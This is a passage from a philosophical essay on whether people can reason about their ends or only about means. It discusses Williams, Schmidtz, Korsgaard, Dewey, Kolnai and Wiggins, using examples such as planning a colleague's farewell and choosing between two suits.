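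Decision theory allows some criticism of what people want. It covers all of a person's ends together, so she may have to give up some leisure if professional success matters more to her. Her preferences must also be consistent. Someone who prefers a dinner to a gathering, the gathering to a book, and the book to the dinner has no utility function, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. But she could restore consistency by reversing any one of these preferences, and nothing in the theory favours one reversal over another.

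Some theorists infer the preferences behind these numbers entirely from what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost anything a person did could then count as maximising her utility, and that a requirement nobody can break is not a requirement. Fehige's view avoids this problem, because a person can fail to do what she believes would get her what she has set her heart on.

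### Deciding what would make an evening entertaining

People often seem to deliberate about ends without estimating any chances, and Williams offers instrumentalists a way to understand this. In *Internal and external reasons* he starts from a model on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of her desires. He thinks this model is too simple, and calls it "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex. He keeps the idea that a person's reasons depend on what already motivates her, but he counts her loyalties and projects among her motives and allows more ways of deliberating from them.

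Hills explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that a person can change what motivates her by deliberating in several ways, and can lose desires as a result. She may work out how to fit several things in by doing them in a certain order, ask which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Someone planning his evening, for example, may think of the theatre, remember how he fidgeted through the last play, and realise that he would rather have friends round for cards. He no longer wants to go to the theatre, but he has wanted to be entertained all along.

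The instrumentalist replies that the colleague only had to find out which farewell the manager's unspoken wishes favoured. Williams's account fills out this reply, because on it she can also draw on her own motives, such as her affection for Maria and her sense of what she would be ashamed of.

Sylvan objects to calling such reasoning instrumental. Suppose a man thinks he should respect his flatmate's privacy, and concludes that he should knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which he has respected it. Sylvan even lists Williams, along with Kolnai, among those who think all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

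An instrumentalist can give up the word "instrumental" here and keep most of her view, but she has to hold that the person's existing motives settle which evening would be entertaining, or which farewell would be good. Even when the question is just which means would be most convenient or pleasant, Williams says only that a person's other motives control the answer, though not necessarily in a clear or determinate way. If the colleague's motives favour neither the dinner nor the gathering, the instrumentalist has to say that the colleague just picks one and could not have picked better or worse.

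### Choosing a final end in order to have one

Schmidtz argues that people can rationally choose even their final ends, and that we can explain how in terms of means and ends. In his example, Kate, who becomes a surgeon, begins with only the aim of settling on some career. He calls this sort of end *maieutic*, after the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Kate achieves hers by settling on surgery, which she then pursues for its own sake.

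A natural objection is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, she must want it only as a means. Schmidtz answers by distinguishing reasons for choosing an end from reasons for pursuing it. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she has achieved her teenage aim of settling on a career and stops pursuing that aim. He compares this to a parked car whose brake fails on a hill. The owner has to go after the car until she has secured it, and then stops, though she values it throughout. Kate, too, can stop trying to settle on a career and still have a reason to operate on people.

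Schmidtz says that whether people really come to love what they chose for other reasons is a matter of psychology. He gives the example that he may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help his career, but he finds it implausible that this rules out his still wanting to write after he retires.

An instrumentalist can welcome this account, because Kate's choice of a final end serves her existing desire to have something to do with her life. The account also supports the bolder claim that every change of end can be redescribed as a choice of means. Schmidtz says he is going beyond a purely instrumental model, on which people have to take their ends as given, but he still relies on ends that people already have. Most people never chose some of these ends, such as surviving and being good at what they do.

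Schmidtz's account better explains why Kate should choose some career than why she should choose surgery in particular, since law or carpentry would also have ended her indecision. Asking which careers she would be good at, or could come to love, might rule out many of them. But if at forty she wonders whether being a surgeon is worth what her family gives up for it, remembering that the choice ended an anxious year at school will not help her much.

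### Korsgaard's objection

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the rule that people ought to take the means to their ends cannot be the only rule of practical reason. The rule is itself a norm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it is supposed to apply to people whether or not they want to follow it. It applies to the man with the toothache even if he has no wish to be efficient. Some instrumentalists reject norms for ends because they see no place for them in a scientific picture of the world, but they then have to explain why a norm for means fits that picture any better.

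The rule also seems to depend on norms for ends. Suppose a man wants to count the blades of grass in a large park, and can do so only if he gives up his job. If he has no good reason to count the grass, it is hard to see how he could have a reason to resign just because counting it requires him to. He could have one if he had good reason to count the grass, but saying that he does applies a norm to his end.

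Many defenders of the rule reply that it does not give anyone a reason to take the means. They say it only rules out intending an end while believing that one must intend a certain means to achieve it and not intending that means. The man in the park can comply either by resigning or by giving up his plan to count the grass, so it does not matter whether the grass is worth counting. But this makes the rule too easy to satisfy. A student who intends to pass an exam, but does not intend to revise, could comply by no longer intending to pass. She would then be consistent, but giving up an end simply because one does not intend the means is not good reasoning. It is also unclear why she should care about being consistent in this way if she has no reason to pass.

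Fehige could answer instead that if a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, she has some reason to achieve any end she really has. The man who has set his heart on counting the grass then has a reason to resign, which he must weigh against everything else he wants. But instrumentalism would then rest on a claim about what is good for people. Korsgaard could reply that this claim is a norm for ends after all, even if it applies to all ends alike.

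In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram describes Korsgaard as arguing that nobody can stop at instrumentalism, which lies between two other views. Nihilism about practical reasons holds that people have no reasons for action, not even reasons to take the means to their ends. More generous views, such as Kant's, hold that people have some reasons whatever they happen to want. Korsgaard argues that anything that could move a nihilist to accept instrumentalism should also move an instrumentalist to accept these further reasons, and that a nihilist can turn any instrumentalist objection to Kant back on the instrumentalist. If the instrumentalist complains that some people are unmoved by Kant's moral law, for example, the nihilist can reply that some people are not moved to take an aspirin even when it would serve their ends. Korsgaard concludes that we should accept the more generous view, because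 she thinks nihilism is not an option for someone who has to act.

Millgram answers that if nihilism is an option, she has shown only that instrumentalism is unstable, not which view to adopt instead. He argues that people are far worse at fitting means to ends, and care less about it, than they think. For centuries doctors used treatments that did not work and made little effort to check them, even though they cared deeply about curing their patients. More recently, many surgeons injected medical cement into fractured bones without reliable evidence that it helped. When two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, some surgeons told a professional conference that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient.

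These cases are evidence about how people reason, but it is less clear that they bear on how people ought to reason. A doctor who never checks whether her remedies work seems to be breaking the rule about means rather than showing that there is no such rule. Millgram, pressed by Fehige, also concedes that parts of his own argument depend on our being competent at means-end reasoning. His reply is not enough to defend instrumentalism. If he is right, Korsgaard has not forced instrumentalists to accept norms for ends, but they still have to explain why anyone should take the means to an end they do not claim is worth achieving.

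## Dewey's continuum of means and ends

Dewey thought that people can seldom hold an end fixed while they look for a way to reach it, as Aristotle's doctor and the instrumentalist's planner do. Someone pursuing an end usually starts with only a rough idea of what it is and how much it is worth, and she works out both as she learns what achieving it would involve. He concluded that nobody can properly assess an end without considering the means to it and the consequences of achieving it. He developed this view in "The Logic of Judgments of Practice" (1915), *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939). Welchman's *Logic and Judgments of Practice* (2002) introduces the 1915 essay as an important statement of Dewey's theory of moral knowledge.

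### When habits fail

Dewey held that people do most things from impulse or habit, with no end in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a hungry newborn, who cries without meaning to achieve anything. Once she notices that crying brings food, she starts to cry in order to get it, and being fed becomes her end. Adults rely on habit to do things like hold a fork without thinking about how.

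Dewey thought of deliberation as an experiment that people carry out in imagination before they act. They start to deliberate when something blocks a habit. They may lack the usual means, the habit may now do harm because circumstances have changed, or they may have to get along with others whose customs differ. A woman who drives to work by the same road every day doesn't wonder how to get there until the council closes the bridge. Then she imagines taking the long way round, catching the train, or asking to work from home, and follows each idea through to its likely results until one prompts her to act.

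An end-in-view is a result that a person foresees and that guides what she is doing now. Dewey illustrates the idea with archery. People threw and shot things before they aimed at anything. They liked some of the results, began to aim at them, and later set up targets because these made shooting more effective and more interesting. So the targets are there for the sake of the shooting. Dewey even writes that "an end-in-view is a means in present action", by which he means that the thought of the target helps the archer aim. This is compatible with her shooting in order to hit the target.

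Dewey's other example is a sailor making for a harbour. The thought of the harbour helps the sailor to steer now, much as the stars do. When he arrives he will have a cargo to unload, so his arrival ends the voyage and also begins the trading. Dewey thought that every end is like this. A degree or a job is the result of what someone has done and also a condition of what she does next. He spoke of a continuum of means and ends because something a person looks forward to as an end becomes, once she has it, a means or an obstacle to whatever follows. A person who asks only whether she can achieve an end leaves out what achieving it will lead to.

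For Dewey, a wish for a better state of things becomes an end-in-view only when someone has worked it out in terms of the means available. People dreamed of flying long before they could do it, and he says that this remained a fancy until they studied how a bird, though heavier than air, stays up. For Aristotle, by contrast, a person who wishes for health already has an end, and she deliberates about how to attain it.

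Dewey partly blamed Aristotle for the belief in fixed ends. People once thought that an acorn changes in order to become an oak, and it seemed natural that human life had a built-in end too. Scientists gave up this way of explaining nature in the seventeenth century, and Dewey thought that moralists should have followed them. This argument is weak on its own, since human beings have purposes even if acorns do not. His better argument is that people who treat a single end as settled stop looking at the other consequences of what they do, like someone who holds a finger close to her eye and concludes that it is bigger than the mountain behind it. Dewey writes that even if a lie would save a man's soul, it would still have the usual effects of lies on people's trust in one another. He thought that statesmen and business executives commonly overlook such effects, and that anyone tends to when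 she wants one thing badly enough.

### Liking something and judging it good

Dewey considered it essential to distinguish two meanings of "value", prizing and appraising. To prize something is to like it, cherish it or hold on to it. To appraise something is to judge how good it is, which involves considering its consequences and comparing it with other things. He compares prizing to eating food, which a person can do without having formed any opinion about it, and appraising to investigating whether the food is nourishing.

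Dewey agrees with Hume about prizing, and he quotes with approval the passage in which Hume denies that passions represent anything. A woman enjoying an ice cream is not making a claim about it, so she is not making a mistake. But suppose, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she finds that ice cream gives her a stomach ache because she cannot digest lactose. She could give it up, take pills, or switch to a lactose-free kind. She considers whether the pills have side effects and how the lactose-free ice cream tastes, and decides that she would be better off with the lactose-free kind. This is an appraisal, and it can be wrong. She has in effect predicted that she will be glad if she eats the new ice cream, and she can test the prediction by eating some.

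Hume would accept much of this, since he thought people may lose a desire when they correct a false belief. Dewey adds that appraising changes what people prize. The woman used to reach for ice cream without thinking, but now she wants a particular kind and can say why. With practice, she may come to like it as readily as she liked the old kind. An instrumentalist can say instead that she always wanted something sweet and no stomach ache, and has now found a way to have both.

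People can appraise things without keeping a list of how much everything is worth. In "Educational Values", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey writes that pupils should at some point appreciate arithmetic, like poetry, for its own sake. A teacher has to compare the worth of the two subjects only when choosing between them, such as when deciding which to teach on Friday afternoon.

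### The walker at the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its main illustration from Dewey's *How We Think*. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. At first she knows only that she cannot go on. She thinks, "I need to jump across", which is a first attempt at both stating the problem and solving it. This leads her to check how wide the ditch is. If it is too wide to jump, she needs a bridge, so she looks for a log. By the time she can say exactly what she needs to do, which is to drag this log to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk over it, she also has her solution.

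Aristotle's geometer works backwards in a similar way, but the square she is trying to draw stays the same throughout. The walker, however, may find that the log is thin at one end, remember that she has poor balance, and decide that the lake is not so attractive after all. Or she may see a hungry-looking bear on the far side of the ditch, which counts against getting there by any route, not just by the log. Aristotle allowed that people drop an end when they find they cannot achieve it. The walker could probably cross, but she drops her end because she no longer thinks it worth the risk. Dewey would say that she could not judge what it was worth until she had looked at the log.

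An instrumentalist can answer that the walker learned some facts but her desires stayed the same. She wanted to reach the lake, but she wanted even more to avoid breaking a leg, and she discovered that she could not count on doing both. Dewey concedes part of this. He says that judgment eventually reaches the plain fact that someone holds something dear, though he thinks she can question that attachment on another occasion.

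To get further, he has to deny that her desire for the lake had a definite object and strength all along. Suppose she sits down by the ditch to think and realizes that shade and quiet were most of what she was after. She stays for an hour and goes home content. It is hard to say whether she gave up her end or achieved it. An instrumentalist like Fehige would say that she discovered what she had wanted from the start. Dewey would say that she set out with only a rough end-in-view and made it more definite at the ditch. Her behaviour that afternoon would not settle which of them was right.

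### How not to roast a pig

Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig* (1822) tells how people in China discovered roast pork. While the swineherd Ho-ti is out one morning, his son Bo-bo plays with fire and burns down their cottage with a litter of pigs inside. Bo-bo touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth, and becomes the first person to taste crackling. The neighbours soon notice that Ho-ti's cottage keeps burning down. When the secret gets out, people all over the district burn down houses to roast pigs, until a wise man works out that they can cook a pig without burning a house.

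Dewey used the story in *Theory of Valuation* to argue that an end's value depends on the means of reaching it. If it didn't, there would be nothing absurd about what these people did, since they wanted roast pork and got it. Their method looks absurd only when we consider what they lost by it and how else they might have cooked the pig.

Dewey's argument is a good one against anyone who considers one end at a time, but few instrumentalists do that. The villagers presumably wanted shelter as well as food, and a decision theorist would include the loss of the house in the utility of each outcome. She would agree with Dewey that the villagers were foolish, and she could explain why without supposing that anyone had reasoned about an end.

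Lamb leaves out the harder case, in which burning a house really is the only way to roast a pig. The villagers would then have to ask whether pork was worth a house. An instrumentalist thinks they would be comparing two desires that already had certain strengths. Dewey thinks they might have to decide, perhaps for the first time, how much each of these things mattered.

### Two suits

In Dewey's 1915 essay, a man shopping for a suit compares the options for price, durability, style and suitability. If he had already decided that only cheapness mattered, he would just take the cheapest. But he hasn't, so he has to decide how much cheapness should count, and what he finds may affect that decision. For instance, a low price counts for less once he notices that the cloth is shoddy. Dewey denies that the man is measuring each suit against an ideal one. Even if he arrived with an ideal in mind,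 he would probably change it somewhat after seeing the suits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the man needs the suit for job interviews. Suppose that he scores two suits out of ten for durability, cheapness and style. Suit A gets 8, 8 and 3, while suit B gets 6, 3 and 9. He usually cares about durability and cheapness twice as much as style, so his weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

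Suit A = 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0

Suit B = 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.4

With the interviews in mind, he changes the weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

Suit A = 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

Suit B = 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.2

He should now buy suit B. The scores are the same as before, so the change is entirely due to the weights. If he keeps the weights for durability and cheapness equal, suit B wins once style has more than about 37% of the total weight. Dewey says that the man sets these weights by deliberating, whereas an instrumentalist says that they follow from his wanting the job.

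She doesn't even need the new weights. On his usual ones, suit A is better by 1.6 points. If wearing suit B would raise his chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, suit B is the better buy whenever the job is worth more than 16 points to him, because a tenth of 16 is 1.6. He cares no more about style for its own sake than he did before, but style is now useful for getting the job.

Dewey answers that wanting the job does not settle how much weight the man should give each quality of a suit. He may expect to care more about clothes once he earns a higher salary, and so buy a suit that he will still like then. Or he may expect to wear this suit only until he gets an offer, in which case durability hardly matters. If he ignores durability and weights cheapness and style equally, suit B scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.5. If he instead gives cheapness a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4, suit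 A scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.4, even though he wants the same job.

The instrumentalist will say that he needs more facts, such as how often he will wear the suit, and that he should consult his other desires, such as how much he minds spending the money. Often this will be enough. But her calculation required him to know whether the job was worth more than 16 points, and he may never have had a reason to put a number on it. Looking at suits may also change his view of the job. If the firm would reject him over the cut of his suit, he might rather work somewhere else. So Dewey seems to be right that people often have to work out their weights while choosing, and that until they do, they have nothing to put into the formula. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether people's weights shift as they choose.

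It is less clear that the man can set his weights well or badly, beyond getting his facts right and being true to what he already wants. If his existing desires don't settle whether the job is worth 15 points or 17, an instrumentalist will say that he just picks. Dewey would tell him to treat his choice as an experiment: buy the suit, go to the interviews, and see whether he is glad of the result. He would learn something from this, but suppose that he buys suit B and comes to enjoy good clothes, whereas if he had bought suit A he would have come to take pride in his thrift. He would be glad of his choice either way, so his gladness cannot show that he chose well. Dewey could reply that the man can go on to appraise the new taste itself, by asking what he gives up for it and what sort of person it is making him, but he will need to give weights to those things too. Dewey has shown that people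 can keep reasoning about any weight that comes into question, but not that this reasoning will favour one answer where their existing desires do not.

### Nissen's objections

Lowell Nissen argued that Dewey's attack on the usual distinction between means and ends fails, and so does the continuum he proposed instead. One of his objections is that the relation between means and ends is not symmetrical. A walker might drag a log in order to reach a lake, but she does not go to the lake in order to drag the log. If means differed from ends only by coming earlier, this could not be explained. Many things come earlier without being means, such as a blister she gets on the way.

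Dewey should give up the idea that means and ends differ only in time. He can still say that a judgment about either may affect a judgment about the other. The lake makes the log worth dragging, and the weight of the log makes the lake less worth reaching, but this does not require anyone to go to the lake for the sake of the log. Nissen also denied that people always prize the means as much as the end. If prizing means liking, he is plainly right, since nobody likes the dentist's drill as much as having sound teeth. Dewey's point was that we can tell how much someone values an end from the care she takes over the means, whatever she says. If a man says that his teeth are precious to him but never books a check-up, we have reason to doubt him.

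Nissen next objects that some means remain external to their end. Flour becomes part of the bread, but the oven does not. Dewey can answer that even external means affect whether an end is worth pursuing. Lamb's villagers were foolish because they ignored the burning cottage, even though it was no part of the roast pork. This answer supports Dewey's claim about how people should appraise ends, but not the stronger suggestion that means and end are two ways of looking at the same thing. That suggestion fits constituent means, like the talk that makes up part of a good evening, much better than it fits a drill or an oven.

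Nissen also accused Dewey of confusing an end with the plan for achieving it. If the walker finds a footbridge further on, she has a new plan but the same end. This is partly a dispute about words, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Dewey uses "desire" for something close to what others call an intention or a plan. But he also has a substantive reply for vague ends such as a successful career, where choosing a plan settles part of what the end is. Reaching the lake is not vague in this way, since anyone can tell whether she has got there. Dewey still needs Nissen's distinction, because if every change of plan were a change of end, he could not say that the walker who looks for a log after finding the ditch too wide to jump is still trying to do what she set out to do.

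Dewey is on firmer ground with Nissen's charge that he fails to do away with the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. He did not need to do away with it. A man can like a suit's style for itself and also hope that it will impress an interviewer, and which of these matters more to him can change from one day to the next. Dewey's view requires only that things do not come permanently sorted into those that are good in themselves and those that are good for something. (Richardson, who draws on Dewey, gives ultimate ends a role that Dewey was reluctant to allow them.)

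Finally, Nissen thought that Dewey came close to the utopian view that means must resemble their ends, so that only peaceful methods could bring about peace. Surgery is an obvious counterexample, since a surgeon has to wound her patient to heal him. Dewey's remarks about lying suggest the more modest view that people who use bad means for a good end also get the other consequences of those means, including the habits they form by using them. How much these consequences matter will vary, so people would have to investigate each case.

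### Dewey's verdict on the farewell

On Dewey's view, the manager who asked for "a good farewell" for Maria had little more than a wish. The colleague's habit when somebody leaves is to pass round a card and buy a cake, but she starts to deliberate because that seems too little for twenty years. She has no ideal farewell in mind, so she compares the dinner, the gathering and the book with one another. A gathering for sixty looks impersonal next to the dinner, but it also makes the dinner look exclusive, since the dinner leaves out forty-eight people, some of whom have worked beside Maria for years. As she decides how much each of these things matters, she forms a definite idea of what would make the farewell good, and by then she will also know which option to choose.

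The colleague should also consider what happens after Friday evening. Maria will be gone, but the rest of the team will still have to work together, and if only half of them were invited, they will remember it on Monday. On Dewey's view, this bears on whether the dinner would be a good farewell at all, so the colleague can't dismiss it as an unfortunate side effect.

Dewey would therefore refuse to call her work mere planning. He would hesitate even if the manager had asked for a dinner for twelve on Friday at the restaurant across the road. The colleague might find out that Maria's daughter is graduating that evening. If the colleague booked the table anyway, because those were her instructions, she would be treating an end as fixed despite just learning a good reason to change it. *Aims in Education*, another chapter of *Democracy and Education*, contrasts aims that belong to an activity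 with aims that other people set from outside. Dewey thought that when some people dictate others' aims, those who do the work serve purposes that are not truly their own.

But the colleague's position differs from the walker's. The lake was the walker's own end, and she would be the one to fall in if she misjudged the log. The colleague is revising an end she shares with the manager and spending money the manager gave her. The manager has not seen what she has seen, and may still have in mind whatever seemed good on the day of the request. On Dewey's principles, she has good reason to tell the manager that the dinner would leave out forty-eight people, so that the manager can reconsider the end as well. If the manager still wants the dinner after hearing this, the colleague cannot tell from Dewey's account of means and ends which of them should decide.

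## Kolnai and Wiggins on deliberating about ends

Dewey thought that people work out their ends and their means together. Aurel Kolnai went further in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962), where he held that someone who is only looking for the means to a settled end is not really deliberating. He took himself to be contradicting Aristotle. David Wiggins also came to think that deliberation is mostly about ends, but he believed that Aristotle thought so too. Millgram's anthology *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (2001) prints their two papers one after the other.

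### The headache and the stomach

Kolnai was born in Budapest in 1900, studied in Vienna, worked as a political journalist and later taught philosophy in Quebec and London. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Exploring the World of Human Practice*, a book of papers by and about him, he described practice as "the management of my concerns" and thought these concerns were too varied to reduce to one.

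Kolnai concluded that finding the means to a settled end is a technical question. As Sylvan describes his position, such reasoning is theoretical and therefore not practical. For example, if a woman wants only to be rid of a headache, a pharmacist can tell her which tablet works fastest, a fact about causes and effects, without caring about her headache. Sylvan's own model of means-end reasoning is someone who intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and so forms the intention to pursue disarmament. Kolnai would say that this person finished her thinking when she worked out what disarmament would lead to, since she has nothing left to consider if peace is the only thing she cares about.

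She usually does have something left to consider, because means have drawbacks, and a drawback matters only if it interferes with something else she wants. Kolnai's examples of ends include relieving a headache and protecting one's stomach. A tablet that is good for the head may be bad for the stomach. The pharmacist knows how likely that is, but not whether this customer would do better to put up with the headache. Kolnai also mentions saving money and visiting a friend. If a woman cannot do both, knowing the price of the train ticket will not settle which to do. Her choice of means is therefore a choice about which end to give up, at least for today.

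Kolnai's claim about means is too strong, and it faces the same objection as Hume's. Fehige's man with the toothache sees no reason to take the aspirin, though he knows everything the pharmacist knows. He has no second end to weigh, so Kolnai, like Hume, cannot say what the man has got wrong. The example does not count against Kolnai's more modest point that people seldom have to think hard about what to do unless at least two of their ends are at stake.

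He also found a difficulty in his own view. Parcels have their weights before anyone puts them on the scales, but it is not clear that ends do. To weigh her headache against her stomach, the woman needs something that both involve, such as discomfort. The headache might last six hours without the tablet, while the tablet would cure it at once but cause two hours of equally bad stomach ache. Taking it would then save her four hours of pain. But in that case comfort is her end, the tablet is the best means to it, and the question is technical again. If there is no such further end, she has to decide for herself how much each thing matters, and her weights seem only to record the choice they were supposed to guide.

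Aristotle could have answered that happiness is the further end, but Kolnai could not, because he thought that people's concerns do not add up to a single one. He did not even count morality among those concerns, since he thought of it as a set of universal demands on a person, and he criticised Aristotle's ethics for conflating morality with those concerns.

Cammack reports that Kolnai came to distinguish ends from what he called "themes" or "interests". Friendship would be a theme, and visiting a particular friend on Saturday would be an end. She takes his themes to be further ends under another name. If so, his ends are means to them, and he disagrees with Aristotle much less than his title suggests. But although people visit their friends because they care about friendship, that concern doesn't determine whether a woman should visit or write, whereas wanting to be in Leeds by noon does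 determine which train she should catch. In one of Kolnai's own examples, liberals, communists and fascists can all argue about what a good constitution would be, so the theme they share settles almost nothing. And when friendship conflicts with thrift, neither theme determines which should prevail. Kolnai explained why deliberation is hard better than he explained how anyone does it well.

### What is toward the end

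In Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we deliberate about "means", but the Greek phrase is *ta pros ta telē*, "the things toward the ends". Wiggins (1980) argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, first published in 1976, that this phrase covers two relations. A cloak is toward the end of keeping warm, and a drug is toward the end of relieving pain, because each helps to cause a result that is already definite. Something can also be toward an end because its existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". Wiggins calls such a thing a constituent of the end.

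One passage he cites is from the *Metaphysics*, where a doctor produces warmth in a patient by rubbing. Aristotle says the warmth is either a part of health or leads to something that is. So the rubbing is toward health as a cause of it, while the warmth may be toward health as a constituent of it.

If Aristotle meant the phrase to cover constituents too, he was denying much less than he seems to be. On this reading, we can deliberate about what would make up a happy life, though not about whether to be happy. John Cooper, Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum defended related readings in the 1970s. Irwin worried that if reason only found the means to ends that desire had chosen, it could not influence our ultimate end. He argued that when practical reason works out the constituents of an end, it forms wishes for those constituents, which are themselves ends. Nussbaum's example is a person who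 decides that running two miles five times a week, except in heavy rain, is part of what health is for her.

Wiggins also appeals to Aristotle's remark that choice is closely bound up with virtue and reveals people's characters better than their actions do. If choosing were only finding efficient means, it would reveal how clever people were rather than their characters. Aristotle seems to think a self-indulgent man's choices show what he wrongly takes a good life to be. Wiggins concludes that choice must extend to "different specifications of man's *end*".

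This argument is weaker than it looks. As Price reads Aristotle in *Choice And Action In Aristotle*, a choice includes the goal as well as the act. Suppose two men each give £100 to a hospital, one to help the patients and the other to impress his neighbours. Their choices show their characters even if neither has ever deliberated about his goal. Cammack's bad man misunderstands his end because of vice, not faulty deliberation. So the remark about character shows that people's choices express some conception of the end, but not how they formed that conception.

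Wiggins relies most on a sentence in Book 6 (1142b31–33), where Aristotle writes that good deliberation is correctness about what conduces to the end, "whereof practical wisdom is a true judgment". In the Greek, the word for "whereof" could refer to the end or to what conduces to it. On the second reading, Aristotle is saying only that a wise person has true beliefs about how to achieve her end. Wiggins takes the word to refer to the end, and concludes that discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, which belongs to practical wisdom. He adds that for Aristotle we wish for something because we think it good, rather than the reverse. Someone who specifies her end is therefore trying to get it right.

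On Wiggins's reading, this sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that a person's ends come entirely from her upbringing. But it doesn't show that she deliberates about them. A wise person might grasp the end in some other way and deliberate only about what conduces to it.

### Deliberating without a rule

Wiggins also offers a theory of how people deliberate outside crafts like medicine. Someone thinking about her own life, he says, usually starts with "an extremely vague description of something I want", such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. Before she looks for means, she has to find a specification that would satisfy her and that she could carry out. If she has trouble finding the means, she may have to look for a better or more practicable specification. For example, a couple who decide that an interesting holiday would be a week's walking in Norway may find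 that the mountain huts are full, and then have to ask what they wanted from the trip.

In a companion essay, *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* (1980), Wiggins explains how people reach decisions. Aristotle describes practical reasoning as having a premise about the good, which expresses some concern, and a premise about what is possible. According to Wiggins, the agent sees that the fact stated in the second premise offers a way to serve the concern. The difficulty is noticing the right fact among the thousands that are true of, for example, the office where Maria works. Suppose the colleague remembers that Maria has kept every card anyone there ever gave her. The book of letters, which had seemed a poor substitute for a party, now looks like the best farewell. The colleague had wanted to thank Maria all along but had not thought of a book as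 the way to do it. Wiggins calls this ability to notice what matters "situational appreciation" and makes it central to practical wisdom.

He does not think a rule could replace it. The rule "include as many people as possible" would lead the colleague to choose the gathering, which would be right for many people who leave after twenty years. She could add exceptions for anyone who goes quiet in a crowd and anyone who keeps old cards, but she would have to notice each of these things first. Aristotle made a similar point about law when he compared decrees that suit their circumstances to the lead rule used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

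Wiggins also finds no sign that Aristotle thought a single scale could measure everything people value. Aristotle calls the idea absurd in the *Politics*, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he denies that knowledge and money have a common measure. Wiggins argues that Aristotle can avoid Kolnai's difficulty without such a scale. For happiness to be the ultimate end, a person only has to be able to ask, whenever she must act, which course would be better from the point of view of happiness. An editor does not need to score two versions of a chapter to judge that it is better without a certain paragraph. Similarly, the woman with the train fare might judge that seeing her friend belongs more in the life she wants than the money does.

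Aristotle says that happiness lacks nothing, which would be an impossible standard if a happy life had to contain everything that anyone values. Wiggins takes him to mean that a happy life lacks nothing that someone who had chosen happiness would think worth bothering with. A surgeon who never learned the violin may therefore lack nothing, although her neighbour's life would be much poorer without the violin.

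Whether this answers Kolnai depends on whether such judgments can be right or wrong. Some mistakes are easy to identify. If the colleague books the gathering because she forgot that Maria goes quiet in a crowd, she has overlooked something that matters to her too, and an instrumentalist would agree. But suppose two colleagues have noticed all the same things, and one still prefers the dinner while the other prefers the book. Wiggins can say that the wiser one will see which is better, but he has no separate test of who is wiser. He would probably say that anyone who demands one is asking for a rule again. This is consistent, but it does not explain how seeing that the book is better differs from simply deciding on it.

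### Cammack's objections

Cammack's main objection is that Wiggins erases the distinction Aristotle was drawing. If "the things toward the end" include decisions about what is to count as the end, she asks, what is left for "deliberation about the end" to mean? She also asks why Aristotle would have separated ends from what conduces to them if we can deliberate about both. He says several times, in both of his main works on ethics and in the *Rhetoric*, that we deliberate about what conduces to ends and not about ends themselves, and he relies on the distinction in many other places.

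Wiggins can answer that whether to pursue the end at all is still left to decide. Susan Bickford, another of the scholars whom Cammack criticises, asks whether a doctor's purpose is to prolong life at any cost or to spare pain. A doctor who has no doubt that she should treat a dying patient well may still wonder whether that means giving him another month or less pain. Cammack agrees that the doctor can deliberate about this, but says that in a particular case the two options are competing means to treating the patient well. Wiggins would call them specifications of that end. The labels matter because they imply different ways of choosing. A doctor choosing between means could compare each option with what she already knows good treatment to be. But if she knew that in enough detail to decide the case, she would not be in doubt.

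Cammack's objection can be made stronger. She accepts that we want the constituents of happiness partly for its sake, so she can allow that they are toward the end in some sense. But a man might deliberate about whether to see a friend tonight, as part of living well, without deliberating about whether friendship is part of living well. Wiggins needs Aristotle to allow deliberation about whether friendship is part of living well too, and the phrase "the things toward the ends" does not show that Aristotle allows it.

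Cammack's other textual objection is that Aristotle never uses his verb for deliberating, *bouleuesthai*, of his own inquiries into happiness. Nussbaum claims that he plainly recognises deliberation about the content of ends, and cites several passages, including the one about warmth and health. Cammack replies that the verb occurs in none of them. The point about the verb is fair, but just before the remark about warmth, Aristotle describes a doctor who reasons from what health is to what must be present if the patient is to be healthy, and so on back to something the doctor can produce. He describes deliberation in almost the same way in Book 3, so he seems to have the same procedure in mind, even if he uses a different word for it.

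The verb occurs in a passage that helps Wiggins more. In the fifth chapter of Book 6, Aristotle says that a person of practical wisdom can deliberate well about what is good for himself, about what conduces to living well in general and not only to health or strength. Cammack could point out that Aristotle again uses *pros* ("conduces to"). But it is hard to see how anyone could deliberate about what conduces to living well in general without forming some view of what living well consists in. The passage makes the absence of the verb elsewhere less important, though it does not prove Wiggins right.

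Cammack also objects that people cannot decide for themselves what their words mean. If a man said his end as a doctor was to advise clients on their tax returns, everyone would assume he did not understand the word "doctor". She thinks there is likewise no such thing as what counts as an amusing evening *for me*. If a game of pool doesn't appeal to me, I can decide against it without defining "amusing evening" more precisely.

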